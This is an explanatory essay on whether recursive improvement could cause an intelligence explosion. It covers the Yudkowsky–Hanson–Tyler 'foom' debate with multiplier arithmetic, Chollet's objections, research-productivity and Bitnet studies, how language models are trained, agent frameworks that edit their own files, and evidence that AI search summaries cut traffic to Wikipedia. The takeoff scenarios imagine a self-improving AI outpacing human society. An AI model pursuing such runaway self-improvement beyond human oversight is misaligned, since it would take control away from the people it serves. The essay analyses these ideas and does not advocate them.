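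A short calculation shows why such a small change matters. As before, one unit of improvement leads to a total of *S* = 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … Multiplying by *k* gives *kS* = *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … If *k* is below 1, we can subtract the second line from the first. Everything cancels except the 1, so *S* − *kS* = 1, and therefore:

*S* = 1/(1 − *k*)

At 0.9994, one neutron leads to a total of about 1,667, while at 1.0006 the total grows without limit. The table shows the running total for some less extreme values, counting the original improvement as the first round.

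| *k* | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.31 | 15.9 | 1,164 | No limit |

Someone living through the first three rounds of a process with *k* at 0.9 could easily mistake it for one with *k* at 1.1, though the first will die out and the second will run away.

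Growth can also be slow when the value is above 1. At 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,156 rounds to double. Fermi's pile completed that many rounds in two minutes, but if each round took a year, doubling would take more than a thousand years. An explosion in Tyler's sense could be too slow for anyone to notice.

Yudkowsky admitted that the comparison is inexact. Neutrons are all alike, but each improvement in technology is a new invention, and nobody has a common unit for counting improvements. At best, *k* is a rough average, and it may change over time. If people make the easy improvements first, for example, *k* could start above 1 and later fall below it.

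His simplest example of a loop that stalls is an optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the computer can run and makes them faster. If it optimises itself and becomes 20% faster, it can find more improvements in the same time, so the next version is 24% faster than the original, and the one after that 24.8% faster. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2 and the total gain can never exceed 20% × 1/(1 − 0.2), or 25%. We might not call a compiler intelligent, but it shows that a system can modify itself repeatedly without exploding.

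### Why better tools may stall

Yudkowsky gave his main reply to Hanson about Engelbart on 26 November. He argued that Engelbart had mistaken the visible part of thinking for most of it. Engelbart was right that cutting and pasting on a screen is much better than struggling with a typewriter. But if he overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is that struggle, an expected improvement of 20% becomes 2%. The rest of the work is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which the brain does through processes that people can't observe in themselves and a mouse can't speed up. A science fiction author had told Yudkowsky that he went back to the typewriter because a word processor made it too easy to keep revising.

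The strength of this argument depends on how much of the work is hidden. If tools can help with only a tenth of a job, even doing that tenth instantly raises output by just 11%, because the other nine tenths take as long as before. But if a computer had instantly done all the preparation that took up 85% of Licklider's "thinking" time, he could have worked almost seven times as fast. Licklider studied only himself, but he did observe his figure, whereas Yudkowsky made up his percentages as an illustration.

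Small improvements in tools may also have large effects. Nielsen (2015), in rough notes on Engelbart's report, points out that a tiny change in a basic ability can affect all the skills that depend on it. Most people cannot multiply 427 by 784 in their heads, but they can do it easily with paper and pencil. His modern example is Scrivener, writing software that keeps research notes separate from drafts. A disciplined writer could do this without the software, but Nielsen thinks building it in greatly improves the results. He offers no measurements, and the gains would not compound, because even a much better novel would not help anyone improve Scrivener.

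Yudkowsky made a similar point when Hanson asked whether he really thought modern computers had made office workers only 10% more productive since 1950, even at creating better computer tools. He replied that what matters is how much of the improvement goes into making still better tools. An office that now handles twice as many invoices may contribute nothing to building better computers.

In his example, a firm becomes 50% more productive, which leads to further gains of 10% and then 1%. The gains stop there, leaving the firm about 67% more productive (1.5 × 1.1 × 1.01 ≈ 1.67). If the rest of the world has a thousand times as many brains, the firm's output as a share of the rest of the world's rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. Its shareholders benefit greatly, but the firm is no threat to the world.

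Even this overstates what a firm could achieve, because most of the progress it uses comes from elsewhere. A software company buys its chips and electricity, and takes many of its ideas from other people's research. Suppose it creates 1% of the progress it uses and becomes 50% better at creating that share. Its total progress is then 0.99 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 1.005 times what it was, a gain of 0.5%. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile in which only 1% of the uranium can take part in the chain reaction. He thought a gain of that size could easily go unnoticed, since companies and universities routinely lose more than 10% of their own scientists' potential by putting obstacles in their way.

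One of the blog's readers had said that a computer mouse left in a room overnight won't have written Windows XP by morning. Yudkowsky granted that Engelbart had succeeded in one sense, since computer mice did take over the world, but slowly and as part of ordinary economic growth.

### Does the argument apply to everyone at once?

This convincingly explains why UberTool would fail, but it is an incomplete reply to Tyler because people and machines together create all the progress they use. If the share in the last calculation is 100% instead of 1%, a 50% gain remains a 50% gain. Yudkowsky's other points still apply. The brain's hidden work could hold everyone back, and improvements may not lead to enough further improvements.

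On further improvements, Yudkowsky conceded on 1 December that human knowledge feeds on itself with *k* above 1, even though human brains have stayed roughly constant. A few days earlier he had denied that using computers to make computers was powerful enough to keep *k* above 1. The two statements are consistent if most of the feedback comes from things like science, professional specialisation and larger populations. But Tyler could fairly reply that a process with *k* above 1 is what he means by an explosion.

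Yudkowsky thought the growth of human knowledge was a different kind of process from an intelligence explosion. People use knowledge to gain more knowledge, including knowledge of how to investigate things, but this doesn't rewrite the brain's methods of thinking, which evolution produced. Farming supported more inventors without giving any of them a better brain. An AI that found a better way to store and retrieve memories could use it in its own thinking, and so become better at finding the next improvement. He expected such a loop either to die out quickly or to take off, with little chance of anything in between.

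A reader, probably Tyler, objected that Yudkowsky considered only the neurons. If we count a person and a computer as one thinker, part of that thinker has been improving for decades. This extended-mind argument doesn't help much here, because the combined thinker still includes the slow brain, which may limit how fast the whole can improve.

On 5 December Yudkowsky proposed a test for such loops, in which a feedback loop is strong if adding to the total speeds up later growth. His example was a man who buys a bond and spends the $500 interest every year. The man earns more than before, but his wealth does not compound. If he habitually invests half of whatever he gets, a $10,000 windfall will let him earn more every year from then on, but if he invests a fixed $100 a year, the windfall makes no lasting difference to how fast his wealth grows.

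Yudkowsky applied the test to Tyler's claim that Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, already reinforces itself because chip engineers use computers. He imagined Intel's engineers in 2008 working with computers from 1998, or with computers from 2018 in sealed boxes so that they could not copy the design. He guessed that neither change would matter much. The next doubling might take 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, instead of 18.

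That would be a very weak loop. Ten years at 18 months per doubling makes computers about 100 times as powerful, and by his guess this would speed up the engineers' work by only about 6%. He contrasted them with imaginary engineers who are themselves software, running on the chips they design. Each doubling would halve the time needed for the next, from 18 months to 9 and then 4.5. Any number of doublings would fit into 36 months, though physical limits would stop the process first.

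Yudkowsky's test is better than his guess about the result. He did not work at Intel, and he invited anyone who did to correct him. If engineers really cannot lay out two billion transistors without current computers, he may well have underestimated how much old ones would hold back the work. But even if the work would stop without good computers, better ones might not speed it up much. The engineers also need electricity, and twice as much of it would not make them work twice as fast. Tyler's observation that nobody could design a processor without computers therefore shows that the loop exists, but not that it is strong.

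### How fast does an explosion have to be?

Part of the disagreement is about what "foom" and "recursive" mean. Yudkowsky accepted that humanity is already in a "foom" compared with the rest of the biosphere. But he wanted to know whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do the same to human society, and he proposed keeping the word for things that go very fast relative to the observer. For an AI, he had in mind weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson was puzzled that Yudkowsky reserved "recursive" for changes to a mind's own architecture, when so many other innovations also make further growth easier.

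Tyler objected that a foom defined in this way would always seem about a dozen doublings away to anyone living through the growth. Yudkowsky's own example of the software engineers supports his objection. The engineers think faster as their chips improve, so life feels normal to them, except that the planets seem to slow down.

Another reader agreed with Tyler but did not find this comforting, because the growth might not include us. That concern seems right, since people's brains run at a roughly constant speed, which gives them a fixed standard of comparison. If computing power began to double every 18 days instead of every 18 months, people would notice, whatever they called it.

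Tyler's usage has a different drawback. He treats the intelligence explosion as part of a "technology explosion" that includes photosynthesis and sexual reproduction, so it is hard to imagine evidence that no explosion is under way. Yudkowsky later distinguished an explosion of intelligence from mere "technological acceleration". By Tyler's definition, the explosion has plainly begun, but we can infer little from that about the next ten years.

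Tyler concluded from his essay that recent history and evolution are a better guide to the future than they would otherwise be, and that a single, highly localised event is less likely to change everything. But neither conclusion follows from the definition. Growth that has been smooth for centuries could still speed up sharply once machines take over work that people now do slowly, and one project could still pull ahead of the rest. Tyler also predicted that people would leave the process gradually, but this could be wrong.

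### What growth alone cannot show

Once the definitions are fixed, Yudkowsky and Tyler agree on a good deal. Yudkowsky never denied that people use tools to build better tools, and Tyler did not claim that a machine of the kind Good described already existed. They still disagreed about matters of fact, above all how strongly better computers speed up the development of even better ones, and what would happen to the pace of progress if people were no longer involved.

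Exponential growth in the past doesn't show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because it can occur even when *k* is well below 1. Suppose that *k* is 0.5, each round takes a year, and the world puts 5% more people and money into research every year. Progress eventually grows by 5% a year too, and is nearly twice what the new effort would produce without feedback. Its graph looks just like that of a process that sustains its own growth, but if the effort stopped growing, the rate of progress would soon level off.

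A reader raised this problem on the blog in 2008. The reader recalled that chip makers had needed exponentially growing investment to keep Moore's law going, and predicted that the money would run out before the science did. Distinguishing the two kinds of growth requires comparing progress with the research effort that produced it.

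## Has better access to knowledge sped up discovery?

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, has made this comparison for science as a whole and sees no explosion. Like Tyler, he holds that people and their tools already form a self-improving system. His essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), in a passage quoted in the blogger Florent Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, describes how a scientist hands much of a problem over to computers, colleagues, paper notes and mathematical notation. The scientist's own thinking may matter no more to the whole process than one transistor does to a chip. But Chollet thinks civilisation's ability to solve problems has grown only linearly, despite all this feedback.

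In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), Chollet argued that discoveries get harder as a field ages, and illustrated this with a small simulation. A new field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, and each makes the most valuable set of remaining discoveries possible with 100 points of effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributed 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet argued that in real science, growing numbers of researchers and better tools roughly cancel out the growing difficulty, so progress stays steady.

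The simulation explains the idea well but is poor evidence for it. Chollet had no data, and he admitted that with an unlimited supply of discoveries, progress would keep pace with effort. In the simulation, no discovery reduces the effort needed for another. He also calls the decline exponential, but the figures fall by 61% and then by 21%, while in an exponential decline they would fall by the same percentage each time.

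In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, Chollet agrees that the internet speeds up science by letting researchers exchange papers and ideas much faster. But he thinks such gains run into "exponential friction", because researchers in a larger community spend more time keeping up with each other's work, newcomers have more to learn, and somebody has already run the cheap experiments.

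### Straight lines and curves

Chollet wrote that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) that a glance at world GDP refutes this. Crivello makes the same point with output per person. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued on his blog that science itself has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics helps engineers build computers, which physicists then use to run simulations.

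Yudkowsky broadly agreed with Chollet, though, that recent scientific progress looks linear. He blamed "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", a problem he would not expect a single unified mind to have.

Feedback can produce either shape. Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, gives the example of a machine that improves at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. Over time *T*, its intelligence grows roughly as *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

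The shape of progress also depends on what we count. Suppose a chip has 1,000 transistors and the number doubles every two years. Engineers add 1,000 transistors in the first two years, 2,000 in the next two and 4,000 in the two after that, so progress is exponential if we count transistors. If we count doublings, progress is linear, at one every two years. So Chollet and Yudkowsky could both be describing the same history correctly.

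Chollet rightly objects to counting papers and patents, because their number rises with the number of people writing them. He prefers a 2018 study by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen. As he describes it, experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past century or more, and the ratings showed no acceleration in any field. But significance has no natural unit. If experts judge each discovery against the knowledge of its day, they may give the same rating to two discoveries that increased what people can do by very different amounts.

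### Eighteen times the effort

The economics paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) compares progress with effort more precisely. It defines research productivity as the growth rate of whatever researchers are trying to improve, divided by the number of researchers. If research productivity stays constant, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth exponential. The paper estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so spending on equipment counts too.

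Bloom and colleagues' best example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to keep this up rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year. They counted research at 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, and tried several ways of estimating how much of it was relevant. Even the most conservative estimate gives an eightfold fall in research productivity. For the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity has fallen 41-fold.

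All this depends on defining an idea as a percentage improvement. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplied the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million, while research effort rose 18-fold. A unit of research effort therefore produced an eighteenth as much percentage growth in 2014 as in 1971, but added about 165,000 times as many transistors per year (3 million ÷ 18).

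Percentages are the right measure for asking whether chip research could have sustained its own exponential growth. If each doubling makes the next one harder by the same proportion, an 18-fold fall in research productivity over 21.5 doublings means that a fixed number of researchers would take about 14% longer on each doubling than on the one before. Had research effort stayed at its 1971 level, chip density would have doubled about ten times by 2014 instead of 21.5 times. Chips would still have become about a thousand times denser, but progress would have kept slowing down.

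These figures already include whatever help engineers got from faster computers, email and search engines. That help did not stop productivity from falling, though productivity might have fallen further without it. Research productivity in the American economy rose slightly between the 1980s and the 1990s, which looks more favourable to the internet. But in the 2000s, when search engines were in general use, it was about 40% lower than in the 1980s.

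This accounting doesn't explain why productivity fell, because badly run research would produce the same figures as ideas that are harder to find. A third possibility is that people need to learn more before they can contribute. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Ben Jones, who found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age and working in larger teams. A search engine can find a paper in seconds, but the reader still needs hours to understand it and perhaps years of training beforehand.

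In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky put rough figures on his older argument that human brains are the main constraint. He guessed that AI researchers who thought a thousand times faster might make progress 50 times as fast, while ordinary researchers with processors a thousand times faster would speed up by a factor of five at most.

### When universities joined a network

Comparing similar researchers who gained access to knowledge at different times can show how much access contributes. American universities joined Bitnet, an early academic network, in different years during the 1980s, which makes such a comparison possible. Bitnet offered email, mailing lists and file transfer, but it predated the web and had nothing like Google.

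*Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) studied 270 universities whose researchers published in seven leading electrical engineering journals between 1981 and 1991. Once both universities in a pair had joined Bitnet, an early computer network, they collaborated about 40% more on average, compared with pairs in which at least one had not joined. Middle-ranked universities gained most, largely by working more with top-ranked ones, especially those nearby. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that the network let researchers divide up the work, with one university running an expensive experiment and another analysing the data. But the total number of papers in the seven journals did not grow, so the study does not show whether researchers discovered more.

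Patents are a better measure of output. Wernsdorf, Nagler and Watzinger (2022), in *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that joining Bitnet led to about 0.3 more university patents a year for every 100,000 people living nearby. Teams of inventors who had not worked together before accounted for much of the increase. Patenting by company inventors, who had no access to the network, did not change significantly, so a local boom is a less likely explanation.

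The quality of the new patents is harder to judge. After a university joined, its average patent received fewer citations and its patents became more similar to existing ones. The total number of patents, weighted by citations, still rose, so the additional patents had some value. Wernsdorf and colleagues also mention a study of firms by Forman and van Zeebroeck, which found that basic internet access had no effect on inventors' productivity.

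Higher output per scientist does not necessarily mean faster progress for a field. If 100 chemists each start publishing two papers a year instead of one, but the extra papers mostly repeat what other chemists are finding, the field learns little more than before and everyone has twice as much to read. The Bitnet comparisons could exaggerate the benefit to science if a connected university simply patented an idea before an unconnected one did. They could also underestimate it, because a connected university's discoveries might help researchers everywhere, including at the universities used for comparison.

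### What scientists read and cite

Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, ran an experiment on access to knowledge. They paid PhD students to write 43 articles on graduate-level chemistry topics that Wikipedia did not yet cover. They uploaded about half, chosen at random, to Wikipedia in January 2015 and held back the rest. They compared the wording of all 43 articles with that of chemistry papers published shortly before and after the upload.

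The wording of later papers moved closer to the published articles than to the ones held back. On average, a Wikipedia article changed about one in every 830 meaningful words in related papers. The effect on each paper is small, but Thompson and Hanley estimate that one article, which cost $100 to write, could influence about 85,000 papers. Because they chose at random which articles to publish, this is strong evidence that free access to a summary changes what scientists write.

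The experiment is much weaker evidence that chemists discover more. The effect of the new Wikipedia articles appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but Thompson and Hanley found no significant effect on the methods sections, where chemists describe their experiments. They point out that they looked only three to nine months ahead, and that many chemists would have planned their experiments before the articles appeared. They also found no sign that the papers closest to the new articles received more citations.

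Easy access may even narrow what scientists read. In *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* (2008), the sociologist James Evans used a database of 34 million articles to show that as journals went online, researchers cited newer articles, and fewer of them. For each additional year of back issues that a journal put online, the number of different articles cited from it fell by 14% on average, according to Research Information's *Online access changes citation patterns*.

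Evans attributes this to how people read: they browse printed journals, but they search online ones and follow links, which quickly lead them to the prevailing opinion. This saves time, and a field may advance faster if everyone builds on the best work. But researchers may also settle on a view too early, like the voters who all copied one source. In the University of Chicago's announcement, *Electronic Research Publications* (2008), Evans compared neglected ideas to films that cinemas drop if nobody watches them in the first weekend.

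Larivière, Gingras and Archambault (2008), in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007*, soon challenged this, finding that citations were spreading over more papers. In the natural sciences and engineering, the share of papers that received 80% of citations rose from 23% in 1990 to 28% in 2005. In medicine it rose from 24% to 33%. They concluded that Evans had found either a marginal effect or an artefact.

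That conclusion is too strong, because they did not test whether online access made any difference. Other factors could have spread citations out while online access narrowed them. Their figures do show that any narrowing was too weak to reverse the general trend before 2005. Citations also don't always rise with readership. The Wilson Quarterly's *virtually invisible* describes a Cornell study in which making articles free brought them many more readers but no more citations.

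A scientist with excellent access to knowledge may still discover little. Crivello quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming on a colleague at Bell Labs who "was always in the library" and could supply references on anything. Hamming predicted that no effect would be named after the colleague, because he read too much. Crivello contrasts him with Einstein, who worked out special relativity while employed at a patent office, with less access to the literature than professors had. Two striking cases prove little about scientists in general. Hamming also called the colleague very valuable. Other people went to him for references, so much of the benefit presumably appeared in their work. Much of a search engine's benefit may likewise appear in the work of its users.

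### Gains that happen only once

Even a large gain from search might not lead to further gains. Yudkowsky discusses this possibility in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), where he asks how much of humanity's lead over chimpanzees comes from better brains. People are also far more numerous, and speech and writing let them share what they learn and build on it across populations and centuries. If the ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, a species gets the benefit of crossing it only once.

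Search may be similar. Once a search engine has cut the time scientists spend looking for papers to almost nothing, no later one can save them as much time.

Yudkowsky then lists arguments on both sides. One is that communication is not enough by itself. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly between brains would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years, so the gain from sharing knowledge depends on how clever those sharing it are. Another is that people may have only just crossed the threshold. We share knowledge slowly and incompletely, and thousands of copies of Einstein who could read one another's thoughts might do far better. Web search leaves much of this room for improvement because it delivers a text but not the author's understanding.

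A possible reply is that going from no accumulation to 1% of what is possible might bring a larger gain than going from 1% to 99%. The printing press is hard to explain on this view. Print came long after speech and writing, yet Yudkowsky notes that the gains that followed it, including the industrial revolution, seem to have been much larger than those from either. This is a good objection if print deserves much of the credit for the industrial revolution, which he does not try to establish.

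He also observes that every gain is in some sense a one-time gain, because nobody can invent the steam engine twice. It would be odd for new gains to run out just now, and he is "extremely skeptical" that all the big thresholds lie in the past. This is a reason to expect more breakthroughs, but it doesn't suggest that search will produce them.

A single improvement in access could still have lasting effects if it makes every later discovery a little easier. Suppose better search raises the multiplier *k* by 10%, once. If *k* was 0.5, it becomes 0.55, and the total improvement from one initial unit rises from 2 to about 2.2. If *k* was 0.95, it becomes 1.045, and the total grows without limit. So how much a one-time gain from search matters depends on how close the human network's *k* already was to 1.

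### What would *k* be for the human network?

The answer depends partly on whether we count researchers as part of the loop. Bloom and colleagues treat the number of researchers as an input when they measure productivity, but for civilisation as a whole, that number is partly a result of earlier progress. Better chips made computers useful to more industries, whose purchases helped pay for more chip research. If we include this growth in people and money, the long exponential rise in world output is some evidence that *k* has been above 1, as Yudkowsky held in 2008. The record of chip research points to slowing growth if we hold the number of people fixed and include only their tools and knowledge.

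The larger loop therefore needs more and more researchers, but Crivello mentions predictions that world population will level off. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI systems could overcome the diminishing returns by taking over AI research, but that loop would no longer depend on the human network.

The internet's contribution is even harder to estimate, because we can't observe the same decades without it. Bloom and colleagues recorded an 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research. Without computer networks, it might have fallen 36-fold, which would mean that networks doubled it, or it might have fallen 18-fold anyway, which would mean that they made no difference. The recorded fall would be the same in both cases. Yudkowsky similarly thinks one-time gains are hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

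The experiments and comparisons avoid this problem, but they cover only half of the loop. Thompson and Hanley measured how an encyclopaedia affected chemistry papers, and Wernsdorf and colleagues measured how a network affected patents. To estimate *k*, they would also have needed to measure how much those papers and patents improved the encyclopaedias, networks and computers that later researchers used.

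## Do language models continue what search engines began?

Readers sometimes improve the sources they use, as when someone looks up a fact on Wikipedia, notices a mistake and corrects it. This feedback depends on people visiting the source. Language models were trained on much the same public writing that search engines index, but they can now answer many questions without sending anyone to it.

### How a language model takes in human writing

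Training starts with a huge collection of text, most of it written by people. The training software shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model gives every possible next word a probability. (Strictly, it works with "tokens", which are words or pieces of words.) The software then adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly so that the word the author wrote would get a higher probability next time. It repeats this for trillions of words.

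The aim is to minimize the average penalty. The penalty for one word is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the author's word. It is 1 if *p* was 50% and about 0.15 if *p* was 90%. Suppose 100 authors wrote "A tomato is a", and 60 continued with "fruit" and 40 with "vegetable". A model that gives "fruit" 90% and "vegetable" 10% has an average penalty of 1.42. Giving them exactly 60% and 40% produces the lowest possible average, 0.97.

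Next-word prediction is therefore a way of pooling what people write, somewhat like counting links or clicks. But most long passages occur only once, so a model can't just keep a giant table, as Google's Navboost does. It has to use patterns that many passages share, and these also let it continue a sentence that nobody has written before.

A model trained only in this way may continue a question with another question, because people often write several in a row. Companies therefore train such models further on human ratings. Raters compare two answers, A and B, and a second model learns to give each answer a score, *r*, that predicts their choices. The usual formula for the chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)), which gives 50% when the scores are equal and 73% when A is one point ahead. Companies then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

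These ratings serve some of the same purposes as clicks in search, but companies pay the raters and tell them what to look for. Companies also train models on tasks whose answers a computer can check, which reduces the need for raters.

### Four differences from search

A list of search results shows where each page comes from. A language model working from its training alone usually doesn't show the sources of its answers, because it has blended millions of texts. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi write that someone with access to both the model and its training text can still trace an answer back to individual authors. Ordinary users don't have that access.

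A search engine also leaves the user to read several pages and work out what they show together, while a language model does most of this before the user sees anything. A model can also write something new. A search engine can find a tenancy law and a sample letter of complaint, but a model can write the letter about a particular leaking roof and, with the right tools, send it.

| | List of search results | Language model alone | AI summary in search |
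|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user see the sources? | Yes | Usually not | Some of them, as links |
| Who combines them? | The reader | The model, mostly in training | The model, when it answers |
| Can it compose a new answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it act? | No | Only with added tools | Not usually |

Google's AI Overviews, the language-model summaries above its search results, still depend on its search engine. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes a version of Google's Gemini model that works alongside the company's ranking system and Knowledge Graph. The model summarises web pages that Google has found for the query, so it also depends on the people who write those pages.

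### Markets, libraries and agents

Farrell and Shalizi first set out their argument in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a *Science* paper written with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and James Evans, the sociologist who studied how online journals changed citations. The four call it a fundamental mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. They put the models in the same class as print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy.

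Farrell and colleagues compare language models to market prices. A buyer of tin doesn't need to know about a strike at a mine or a new factory abroad, because the price reflects both. The price leaves out nearly everything people know about tin, but it lets millions of them coordinate. A language model, they argue, similarly provides a useful but incomplete summary of what people have written. Unlike a library catalogue, it also lets users rework the material, for example by turning ornate prose into plain language. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the people who rated the model's answers.

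To explain why chatbots seem like somebody, Farrell and colleagues say that people have always passed on information through invented characters, and they call chatbots the successors of Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. Shalizi (2025) describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

This extends the pooling claim from search engines to language models, with equally good evidence. Farrell and Shalizi also come close to Tim Tyler's view of history when they write that the Singularity began two centuries ago, with the Industrial Revolution. But knowing where a system's material came from doesn't tell us what the system can do with it. A doctor also learns mostly from other people's writing, but we don't regard her as a channel for her textbooks, because she examines patients and changes her mind when a treatment fails.

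Farrell and colleagues accept that agents, unlike cultural technologies, can perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise models of it, and set themselves new goals. In March 2025 they saw no reason in principle why a machine could not do this, but they judged that all existing systems were still very far from it and that simply making language models larger would not help.

Since then, developers have surrounded language models with software that lets them act. The philosopher Holly Lewis describes one such framework, OpenClaw, which wakes the agent on a schedule and loads files that hold its instructions, its character and a summary of its past. The agent can use tools, start other agents to handle parts of a task, and edit its own files, which changes how it behaves next time. Lewis argues in *Autoreflection* (2026) that if an agent were reducible to its language model, nobody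 would need the surrounding software.

Lewis studied 290,251 posts from the first twelve days of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and examined three agents closely. In one method from Islamic scholarship, a saying is only as reliable as the chain of people who passed it on. Lewis found agents using this method to check the security of software that other agents offered them. The method came from people, as Farrell and colleagues would expect, but its inventors could not have imagined this use. Three cases cannot show how common this is, and people generally still choose what agents are for.

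The two descriptions are compatible. A company is a social technology that can also act, and a language model inside an agent could be one too. For the explosion claim, it matters more whether such a system can add to the knowledge it learned from. It would depend less on people for new knowledge if it could try things out and keep what works, rather than only rearrange what they have written.

### Fewer clicks

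Wikipedia shows how search used to support its sources. *Wikimedia, the commons, and the new AI knowledge loop* (Tarkowski and Valdelli, 2026) describes the cycle: volunteers write articles, Google shows them to searchers, and a very small share of the people who click become editors or donors. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, estimates that it has about 273,000 editors and 1.5 billion monthly readers, or one editor for every 5,500 readers.

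AI summaries interrupt this cycle by reducing clicks. In Pew's data from March 2025, people clicked on results about half as often when a summary appeared. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* and found that the gap remained after controlling for the length and form of each query and for differences between users. People clicked on a source cited in the summary on about 1% of visits, and they stopped browsing after 26% of pages with a summary, compared with 16% of pages without one.

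An experiment is better evidence of cause. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recruited 1,065 Americans in January 2026 and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, it left Google as it was. For another, it removed any AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. (A third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it.)

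About 42% of searches triggered a summary. On those searches, people who saw the summary clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, and people whose summary the extension had removed clicked on 0.61, so the summaries cut clicks by about 38%. On other searches the two groups behaved alike, and neither searched more than the other. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that links inside the summaries supplied about 8% of all clicks. They also found that people without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. All the participants used Chrome on desktop computers, so the effect on phones could differ.

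Chatbots send even fewer readers to their sources. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) found from American desktop browsing records that people went on to another site in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The real gap may be wider, since one session can contain several questions. UCLA Anderson Review, citing the research firm SparkToro, reports that up to 68% of American Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a public website. That figure includes searches without an AI summary.

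### Fewer visits to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimated the effect of Google's AI Overviews on Wikipedia's traffic by comparing its language editions. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of search in the United States in May 2024, but not in Germany or France by the end of that year. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while German Wikipedia's readers are mostly in Europe. The comparison covers 499,927 articles that exist in both English and German.

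| Average monthly visits per article from search engines | December 2023 to April 2024 | May to December 2024 | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,222 | 3,559 | 0.843 |
| German | 624 | 557 | 0.892 |

Visits fell in both languages, perhaps partly because people look things up less in summer. The English ratio was 0.843, about 5.5% below the 0.892 it would have been if English visits had fallen only as much as German ones. A similar comparison with French gives 4.8%. If the whole effect fell on American readers, their visits dropped by roughly 14% (5.5% ÷ 0.4).

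The method assumes that nothing else changed search traffic in English more than in German or French. Agarwal and Sen point out that the method cannot rule out such a change, and Google disputes the measure of referrals (Southern, 2026, *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*). The figures are also from 2024, and Google now shows summaries much more often. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026) cites an estimate that summaries appeared in 43% of American searches in mid-2026, up from 15% a year earlier.

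Wikipedia's total readership has fallen further. Tarkowski and Valdelli report that human page views dropped by 8% in 2025 and by 11.7% in the first five months of 2026. The 12.4 billion views in May 2026 were the lowest monthly figure since current records began in 2015. These counts depend on telling people from bots, which is difficult. An apparent surge of readers from Brazil in May 2025 turned out to be bots, according to Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media*. Pew Research Center reports that bots produced more than 88 billion views in 2025.

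AI summaries probably explain only part of this decline. An analysis in The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, questioned the "convenient explanation" that AI summaries caused a 23% fall in visits between 2022 and 2025, and suggested a change between generations as a possible cause. The Wikimedia Foundation blames social media as well as AI.

It is even less certain that the loss of readers has reduced contributions. Tarkowski and Valdelli list a fall in editing caused by AI among the more hypothetical effects. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study of articles that resembled ChatGPT's output. The study found a clear fall in readers after ChatGPT's release but weaker evidence of a fall in editing. Committed volunteers do most of the editing, and they may continue for years after casual readers have left. The damage would then appear later, when too few newcomers replace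 them.

### Fewer questions on Stack Overflow

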